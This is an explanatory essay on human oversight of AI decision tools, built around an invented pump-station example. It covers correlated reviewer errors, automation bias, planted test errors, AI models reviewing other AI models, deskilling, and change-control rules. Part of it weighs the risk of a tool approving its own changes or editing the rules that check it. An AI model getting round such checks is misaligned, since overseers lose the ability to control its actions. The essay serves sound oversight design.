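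P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *r* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The square root is the product of two standard deviations, because an event with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. In this example the product is about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.5 adds about 3.3 percentage points and raises the total to about 3.8 per cent.

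| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 38 |
| Tool wrong, supervisor right | 45 | 12 |
| Tool right, supervisor wrong | 95 | 62 |
| Both right | 855 | 888 |

If the supervisor's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the tool's, she catches 12 of the tool's 50 errors instead of 45, although her own error rate is the same. A much weaker reviewer, who is wrong 30 per cent of the time but whose errors are independent of the tool's, would catch 35, though he would also dispute 30 per cent of the tool's correct recommendations.

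The tool and the supervisor can err on the same cases even if she never sees its output, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that in the hardest tenth of cases the tool errs 41 per cent of the time and the supervisor 55 per cent, while in the rest they err 1 and 5 per cent of the time. Their overall error rates are still 5 and 10 per cent, but both are wrong in about 2.3 per cent of cases, nearly all of them hard ones. Hiding the tool's screen from the supervisor would not prevent these shared errors. She would need information that makes the hard cases easier for her, such as the bearing's temperature.

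### Sources of dependence

A supervisor who reads the recommendation "continue" first may look for a reason to disagree with it instead of assessing the bearing's condition. The EDPS warns that a system's output can frame choices in this way.

The tool may also select the evidence. If it condenses a long maintenance log into three lines and leaves out a fitter's note that the sensor felt loose, the supervisor will find no reason to doubt the sensor, however carefully she reads the summary. An explanation from the tool has a similar weakness, because if the tool has misinterpreted the data, its explanation will usually contain the same error. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate.

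Reviewers who are short of time are more likely to agree with a recommendation, since approving it usually takes one click and rejecting it requires a reason. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops aimed to design better screens, so they are better evidence of how such checking feels than of how many errors it catches.

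Finally, refusing a recommendation may be worse for the supervisor than for the company. Suppose that a missed fault costs the company £20,000 and a needless replacement costs £2,000. If the only options are to keep running a bearing or replace it, the company does best when the supervisor replaces every bearing with more than about a 9 per cent chance of being faulty. But if her manager treats both mistakes as equally bad, she will replace only those with more than a 50 per cent chance. She may judge the evidence correctly and still accept a recommendation to continue when the chance of a fault is between 9 and 50 per cent. The EDPS also reports field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's.

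### Judging before seeing the advice

A plant can ask supervisors to record their own judgement before the screen shows the tool's recommendation. They can then compare the two, and anyone who reads the record can see when they changed their minds. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent tasks.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues compared seeing an AI's advice before and after making a first judgement, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a judgement first can therefore protect people from bad advice but also lead them to reject good advice. The doctors in the simulated ward also judged first, but no group saw the advice first, so that experiment can't show how much the order contributed to the result.

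In *blind second reading*, another person judges the same case without seeing the tool's output or the first person's verdict. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel form of the "four-eyes principle" from a sequential one, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision. If the tool errs in 5 per cent of cases and two supervisors each err in 10 per cent, all independently, then all three are wrong in 0.05 per cent of cases. If the second supervisor always follows the first, the figure is 0.5 per cent, the same as with one supervisor.

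The sequential form is still suitable when the second person needs to question the first person's reasons. The EDPS gives no trial results for either form. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI support found more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, so a second human reader is not always the best use of a specialist's time. But the trial compared entire screening procedures, so it doesn't show what blinding adds.

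Reflection prompts are a cheaper remedy. The screen might prompt the supervisor to name one reading that does not fit the recommendation, or show the recommendation only when she requests it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before seeing the advice, request it or wait for it. They accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations, but they rated the most effective designs worst. Supervisors who dislike a prompt will probably learn to type "none" to get past it, so a plant should test whether the effect lasts for months.

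### Evidence from outside the tool

Access to the original evidence lets a supervisor notice what the tool left out, but access alone may achieve little. In the nursing experiment, misleading percentages did harm even though the patient's data were on the same display. A plant could require supervisors to check the evidence, for example by entering the latest temperature from the pump's own gauge before they can approve a recommendation.

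Original readings can't reveal a fault in the instrument that produced them. On pump 3, the raw signal from the loose sensor is as misleading as the tool's summary of it. A technician with a handheld meter gets a reading that doesn't depend on that sensor. If the meter misses one faulty bearing in ten for unrelated reasons, the technician will catch about 90 of every 100 errors that loose sensors cause, while a supervisor who looks only at the screen will catch almost none.

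The second measurement should preferably be of a different kind from the first, because two vibration meters would both miss a fault that first appears as heat. The case for this remedy rests more on how instruments fail than on trials of reviewers, but it is strong because the remedy works even when the reviewer trusts the tool completely.

### Workload and planted errors

If a proper check takes six minutes, a supervisor can do ten an hour. A tool that issues 30 recommendations an hour leaves her two minutes for each, so she will have to skip something. The right cap on workload depends on the task, and a plant can find its own by giving groups of supervisors different workloads in a joint test and seeing at what workload they start to accept more wrong recommendations.

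A plant that can't afford three supervisors could review every proposal to change a setting but only a sample of the recommendations to continue. The EDPS points out that reviewers of a sample usually see a decision after it has taken effect, when harm may already have happened. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. That would still miss pump 3, where the tool's confidence is high, so some of the sample should be random.

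Planted errors keep reviewers alert and show how well they are performing. The EDPS gives the example of Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic but fictional threats to the X-ray images that security staff are screening. The threats appear unpredictably, and the software immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed one. The EDPS says this maintains vigilance but gives no figures.

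A supervisor who handles 40 recommendations a shift for 250 shifts a year handles 10,000 a year. If one in a hundred is a planted error, she judges 100 planted errors a year, enough to estimate the share she accepts to within about 10 percentage points. The plant must ensure that a planted error never affects a real pump. For a false "continue" recommendation, it can use recordings from a bearing that fitters have already replaced, labelled as coming from a pump that does not exist. It should also tell supervisors never to ignore a warning because they suspect a test.

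### What override rates can show

Many organisations count how often people reject a tool's recommendations, because the figure is easy to collect. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. If the system was right 95 per cent of the time, officers who judged every case correctly could have produced that figure. If it was right only 80 per cent of the time, officers accepted wrong recommendations in at least 15 per cent of all cases.

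A high rate is no better evidence than a low one. In this invented example, three supervisors each receive 1,000 recommendations, 30 of which are wrong.

| Supervisor | Overrides | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each pump carefully | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Rejects a few at random | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Distrusts the tool | 300 | 24 | 276 |

The first two supervisors have the same override rate, but one catches nearly every error and the other almost none. The third rejects ten times as many recommendations as the first but stops fewer wrong ones. The supervisor who rejects recommendations at random would meet a manager's target override rate of 3 per cent.

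Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level. If overrides halve in the month after the company doubles the workload, and neither the tool nor the pumps have changed, supervisors have probably stopped checking some cases. Differences between supervisors are also worth investigating, such as when one overrides 1 per cent of recommendations and a colleague on the same pumps overrides 8 per cent. To find out who is right, fitters have to open a sample of the pumps, including some on which the supervisors agreed with the tool.

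### A second AI model as the reviewer

A company might try to save the supervisor's time by having a second AI model check the first, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that language models' errors are far from independent. If the errors were independent, two models that each erred in 5 per cent of cases would both be wrong in only 0.25 per cent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. The models may have agreed partly because some wrong options are tempting to anyone, including people.

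Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. Pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often in the larger set and 2 points more often in the smaller one. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so better models don't solve the problem either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

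Polling many models also helps less than expected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. If 15 models were each right only 75 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time, so although weak models may have outvoted strong ones, that isn't enough to explain the result.

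The figures of 42, 60 and 87 per cent describe models that have already failed. A plant manager also needs to know how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this by dividing the number of times both models give the same wrong answer by the number of times at least one is wrong. It then compares the result with what their error rates would predict. Suppose two pump models each make 50 errors in 1,000 cases and share 30 of them. At least one is wrong in 70 cases, so the score is 30/70, or 43 per cent. If their errors were independent, the score would be under 3 per cent.

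*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. These figures compare the sizes of forecasting errors, so they don't apply directly to yes-or-no decisions. But if the two pump models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, both models would be wrong in about 3.9 per cent of cases. The second would catch about 11 of the first one's 50 errors, instead of the 47 or 48 expected if their errors were independent.

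Eleven errors may still be worth catching, since a second model costs little to run. The plant could send every disagreement to a person and give much less weight to agreement. A second model would be a better check if it worked from oil samples and temperatures, because a loose vibration sensor could not affect its output.

Shared errors can also make a test unreliable. If a company uses one language model to grade another, the grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

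### Loss of skill

A supervisor needs to be able to judge a bearing without the tool. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in a 1983 paper, which the EDPS discusses, that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. The operator may also get worse at the task once the machine does most of it. If the supervisor's error rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that she and the tool are both wrong doubles, even if their errors stay independent.

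The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The tool was then on some days and off others, at random. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out the examinations in both periods.

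Before the AI tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps.

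The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly altered the result, but unrecorded differences could still have affected it.

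*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study does not include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel (withdrawal time), which could strongly affect how much they find. It also notes that detection was low by American standards, which set a target of 35 per cent. *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who likewise warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

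Another figure in the study gives reason for doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Trials of such tools usually show an increase. The doctors may have come to rely on the tool so heavily that it couldn't make up for the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed almost the same.

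In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a different AI tool. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than counting adenomas.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
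| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced, but this does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two results may also be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using the tool, in which case they would have lost attention more than skill. Even a temporary decline would matter at the pump station, where the tool stays in use and operators need their own judgement on the day it fails.

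Other studies are more encouraging but no more conclusive. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after they began using it, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may have improved anyway over the study's three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later examinations, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

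The Polish doctors regularly practised without the tool, so if the tool caused their decline, such practice was not enough to prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet. A plant could have technicians judge some pumps unaided each week and then tell them what the fitters found inside, since practice without feedback may only reinforce bad habits.

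### What independence costs

Independent review takes longer. Suppose a supervisor needs two minutes to read and approve a recommendation, but eight if she first reaches her own judgement from the original evidence. For 1,000 recommendations a month, that is an extra 100 hours. She will also disagree with the tool more often. In the example at the start of this section, there are 140 disagreements when errors are independent and 74 when the correlation is 0.5. If a technician spends half an hour on each, the 66 additional disagreements take another 33 hours.

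In return, the number of cases in which both the tool and the supervisor are wrong falls from 38 to 5. The plant spends about four hours for each shared error it avoids, which is worthwhile if the error is missing a failing pump that could overheat a vessel, but excessive if it is a needless oil change. Some remedies add less time. Fogliato and colleagues found that recording a provisional reading first did not lengthen the radiologists' work.

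The supervisor also disputes more correct recommendations when her errors are independent of the tool's: 95 in 1,000, compared with 62 at a correlation of 0.5. If her view always prevailed, the final error rate would be her own 10 per cent, twice the tool's, however independent she was. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding aim of oversight as "synergy", in which people stop wrong outputs, let good ones through and do better than either the person or the AI alone. Independence can achieve this only if a disagreement leads to a further check, such as a technician taking a meter reading, instead of automatically accepting one side's answer.

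The plant has to decide beforehand whose answer stands when there is no time for a further check. If a bearing may seize, the plant could take the safer answer and switch to the standby pump. A proposal to raise the alarm limit can wait, so the old limit can stay in force while two engineers judge the proposal separately.

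## Who may authorise a change to a system or component

Someone has to authorise a higher alarm limit even if both engineers favour it. Suppose pump 4 has set off its alarm eleven times in a month and technicians have found nothing wrong each time. The tool recommends raising the pump's limit from 7 to 10 millimetres per second, and the plant puts the proposal through change control.

### One alarm limit, step by step

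| Step | What people do | What the tool can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An engineer writes down the new limit, the reason for it and how long it should last | The recommendation and the record of eleven alarms |
| Assessment | Operations, maintenance and control staff look for effects on other equipment and procedures | An estimate of how many alarms a limit of 10 would have prevented |
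| Independent review | An engineer who did not write the proposal examines the evidence | The original readings |
| Approval | The engineering manager signs, refuses or sets conditions | Nothing |
| Execution | A control technician changes the setting and records the old one | Nothing |
| Verification | A second technician feeds in test signals of 9.9 and 10.1 | Readings from the following weeks |
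| Way back | Any shift supervisor may restore the limit of 7 | A warning if vibration rises unexpectedly |

At the first step, the tool's advice is a reason to consider the change. It is decent evidence that the present limit causes needless alarms, but it doesn't show why the engineers chose 7. Suppose a failing bearing's vibration rises by 0.5 millimetres per second each day and the bearing seizes at 12. An alarm at 7 gives ten days' warning, while an alarm at 10 gives four. If a new bearing takes six days to arrive, the higher limit could leave the plant with a seized pump and no spare bearing. The tool has data on vibration but not delivery times, so only the people doing the assessment can discover this problem.

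The reviewer might also ask whether the alarms were false. Perhaps pump 4 has a loose mounting bolt and shakes whenever pump 3 starts. Tightening the bolt would then stop the alarms without changing the limit.

The manager could approve the higher limit for pump 4 only, for three months, on condition that the plant keeps a spare bearing in stock. The expiry date is useful because people tend to forget temporary settings. Restoring the old limit of 7 should need less permission than raising it did, since the plant has already assessed that limit and a supervisor worried about a bearing shouldn't have to wait for a meeting.

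### Who may approve under existing rules

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, requires employers at plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to have written procedures for managing changes. Before any change, these procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time it needs and who has to authorise it. Before the affected part of the process starts up, the employer must also inform and train the people whose work will change.

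The standard exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A new bearing for pump 2 from any supplier is exempt if it meets that specification, but a cheaper one rated for a lower temperature than the design requires is not. A new alarm limit would probably need the full procedure, because the standard counts alarms as process equipment.

OSHA's paragraph on changes lets the employer choose who approves them. It does not require the approver and proposer to be different, and it does not expressly exclude software. But a tool that raised a limit a second after proposing the increase would be unlikely to comply unless somebody had already assessed the effects of that change.

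US nuclear plants follow a more detailed rule, section 50.59 of the federal regulations. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of the rule, allows the company that holds a plant's licence to make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The change must not alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. These refer to the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. The company needs a licence amendment first if the change would

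- increase the frequency or consequences of an accident more than minimally,
- increase the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in safety equipment more than minimally,
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result,
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, or
- depart from the methods of analysis in the report.

The report also covers operating procedures, including assumed operator response times. If the analysis relied on an alarm to give operators ten minutes to start another pump, and a higher limit would leave them only four, the company might need the NRC's approval. The company keeps a written evaluation of each change it approves itself and reports these changes to the NRC at least every 24 months, so the NRC may learn of a change long after it has taken effect.

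NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would let companies approve more changes themselves. They could use calculated risks to show that any increase in risk is no more than minimal, and could adopt new methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the public comment period closed on 31 August and the NRC plans to publish the final rule on 26 February 2027. Under these rules, if an AI tool both proposed a change and estimated its risk, a single error could produce both a bad proposal and the evidence that it needs no outside review.

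Aviation separates the worker from the checker more strictly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bars airline staff from doing a required inspection of their own work. These inspections cover work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. An authorised person then approves the aircraft for return to service, but that approval does not cover a new design. A major alteration must follow FAA-approved technical data.

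Software companies mostly set their own rules. Typically, a programmer submits a *pull request* (a proposed change to the code), and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the main version. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires that when a company reviews its code manually, someone other than the author does the review and management approves the change before release.

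### Changes that an AI tool proposes

Rules specifically for changes that an AI tool proposes are hard to find, even in industries whose regulators have studied AI closely. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, says a review found the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI.

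*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported in September that the review still found potential gaps in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides. One category of gap is "implied manual actions", which presumably covers guidance that assumes a person will act. The NRC's working group preferred writing guidance to making new rules or leaving things as they were. Dennis observed that without guidance, applicants and evaluators find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

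International bodies have also concentrated on principles. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* describes a paper in which the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators discuss managing AI according to its autonomy and the consequences of failure. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency recommended creating a group to develop technical guidance on matters such as AI "safety envelopes" and validation.

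In medicines manufacturing, PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would put the AI model itself under change control. Who approves the changes the model proposes is a separate question. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) notes that existing US and EU manufacturing rules do not specifically address AI, and adds that inspectors may ask who has authority over both model changes and decisions. A plant with a pump tool should settle both, because a new version of the tool can alter its recommendations for every pump at once.

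### When there are too many changes to review

Staff at the pump station may consider one new alarm limit a month, but a software company can make thousands of changes in that time. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced the senior sign-off rule described earlier. Amazon denies introducing it.

The report followed a bad week for the company's shopping site. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, counted four high-severity incidents, including a six-hour outage in which customers could not check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the newspaper had seen internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread effects, and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* adds that the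 documents mentioned AI tools for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly emailed staff about the sign-off requirement.

Amazon, however, says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. The company also says that reports of new approval requirements are false and that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. GeekWire reports that Amazon's cloud division had disputed an earlier Financial Times report that blamed its AI coding tools for at least two outages.

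Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the documents are not public and Amazon has a commercial interest in defending its tools. The rule is therefore poor evidence of what large companies require, and neither account shows whether senior approval prevents outages. If Amazon's version is right, a rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered the one incident that involved AI, because the tool only gave advice and an engineer acted on it. Limiting how much one engineer's mistake could affect would have helped whether or not the engineer had used AI.

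*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what happens to human review as the number of changes grows. It studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

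To estimate the effect on output, they compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after starting to use AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is a gain of about 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

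Total output grew more, because it also includes company-wide trends. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while about half continued to get a human approval without a comment. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives roughly the following numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start:

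| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests (rounded) | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more changes than before, and the number of reviews in which they left comments rose by about two-thirds. But the number of changes that went through without any human review rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered 84 per cent of pull requests by the end of the study, up from about 19 per cent. Late in the study, the company began to let software approve some changes automatically.

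A reviewer may approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The study also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-labelled code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and outages, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. The trends in review also come from one company, without a comparison group. A firm that makes customer-support software can probably tolerate more undetected errors than a chemical plant.

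A senior sign-off rule would add to this workload. The study's sample includes 163 engineers below senior level and 181 at senior level or above. If each of the 163 submitted 44 changes a month, about the average at the end of the study, and the senior engineers shared the approvals equally, each senior engineer would have about 40 changes a month to approve. At half an hour per change, that would take each of them 20 hours a month. A company could probably spare this time, but the engineers might approve changes quickly instead of carefully. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitoring the code that people no longer review.

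### The argument against self-authorising changes

Since human review is expensive and often superficial, a company might consider letting the tool put its own proposals into effect. The argument against this has five premises:

1. The proposer should not be the only judge of its own proposal.
2. A change can move the system outside the range in which people tested the tool.
3. A change can affect components on which the tool has no data.
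4. Some changes are impossible to undo.
5. Many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody approved.

An error that leads a tool to propose a change can also lead it to approve that change. If the tool mistakes the effects of a loose bolt in pump 4 for false alarms, checking its proposal against the same readings will probably repeat the mistake. The best objection to requiring human approval is that human approvers often share the proposer's blind spots. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear power that automation bias affects even experts who use highly accurate systems, and that these experts also consider fewer hypotheses. An engineer who learns about the pump only from the tool's summary will probably miss the loose bolt too.

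This weakens the case for a routine signature, but even a partly dependent approver catches some errors. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the supervisor caught 12 of the tool's 50 errors. The plant would do better to give the approver other evidence, such as a technician's inspection of the mounting, than to remove the approver.

The premise also doesn't establish that the other judge must be a person. A second AI model might do if it makes different mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two humans and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. One AI reviewer therefore added a fairly different view to a human panel, but additional AI reviewers were much more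 repetitive. Overlap between reviews of scientific papers is only indirect evidence about missed faults in pumps, but it favours combining a person with a model over relying on several models.

Raising the alarm limit could also make the tool less reliable. While the limit was 7, fitters replaced most worn bearings before they reached 10, so the records contain few that ran for long between those values. After the change, more pumps will run in that range, and the tool's measured sensitivity of 95 per cent may no longer apply. The engineers have little experience of that range either, but they can consult the bearing's manufacturer or another plant, and they can decide to test the tool again before relying on it at the new limit.

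The premise doesn't apply to every change. Lowering the limit from 7 to 6.5 would keep the pumps within familiar conditions. A written rule outside the tool could check whether a new setting stays within the tested range, as long as the tool can't edit the rule. This check would take less effort than a meeting and would probably be more consistent.

The delivery time of a new bearing shows how a change can have effects outside the tool's data. A language model with access to every procedure and stock list might find connections that a busy engineer forgets, so it would be sensible to use one in the assessment. But more records help only if they are accurate and complete. According to Amazon, the inaccurate advice there came from an outdated wiki. In a plant, some knowledge may never be recorded, such as a fitter's habit of checking pump 4 by hand whenever the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds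 less often, the fitter will also check the pump less often.

There are good reasons not to require the same approval for every change. Most software changes are easier to reverse than a damaged bearing is to repair. A company can often restore the previous version within minutes, and waiting for approval can leave customers exposed to a known security flaw. But restoring old code doesn't recover deleted customer records unless the company has a backup, and someone has to notice the harm before reversing anything. Raising an alarm limit is especially risky because it removes one of the warnings that would reveal the mistake. People should decide beforehand which changes count as reversible, because a tool that is wrong about a change may also be wrong about how easily people can undo it.

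Small changes can add up to a large one even if each seems reasonable. If a plant treats any increase of up to 5 per cent as minor, eight successive increases can take the alarm limit from 7 to 10.3. Human approval of each step may not prevent this, since eight supervisors could each sign one without noticing the total. The nuclear rule, section 50.59, is only a partial safeguard. The company evaluates a new change against a safety report that already includes earlier ones, so the evaluator can see the plant as it now is, but several minimal increases could still add up to a substantial one.

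A tool could track the total more reliably than a series of supervisors if it always compared the new setting with the same original value. The plant could use the limit from its last full hazard analysis and require a new assessment for any setting more than 5 per cent above it, however many steps led there. OSHA requires plants covered by its standard to update that analysis at least every five years, with a team that includes someone who knows the particular process. That team could decide whether a higher limit should become the new starting point.

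## When a machine may act without approval of each case

The pump station's engineers have pre-authorised one action, switching to the standby pump. Companies and regulators could extend this arrangement to many other decisions. The argument for doing so is that human approval has drawbacks, and that a person who checks a good tool's recommendations sometimes makes the results worse.

### What approval costs

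Approval takes time. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes an AI system that works through production plans overnight and leaves a queue of recommendations that cannot take effect until somebody approves them. Delay can also hurt the people approval is meant to protect. For example, a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets goes untreated until a doctor approves the renewal.

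People also reject good recommendations. Doctors in the simulated ward stopped 29 per cent of the safe doses. Radiologists can be just as sceptical, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78 per cent of them, but its help did not make them more accurate on average. Rajpurkar blames "automation neglect", or giving the AI's output too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and its uncertain predictions did harm. He therefore proposes that AI alone read the cases in which it is confident and clinicians read the rest.

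### People with AI against AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, plausible range −0.39 to −0.07).

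People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. They classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the tool.

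In over 95 per cent of these arrangements a person made the final decision, as under a rule of human approval. But most of the AI systems were older types, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23, taken alone, showed no overall effect. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI, because even if the two are equally good, one will score higher by luck in any one experiment, and the combination has to beat that score.

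Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found similar results across 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain this.

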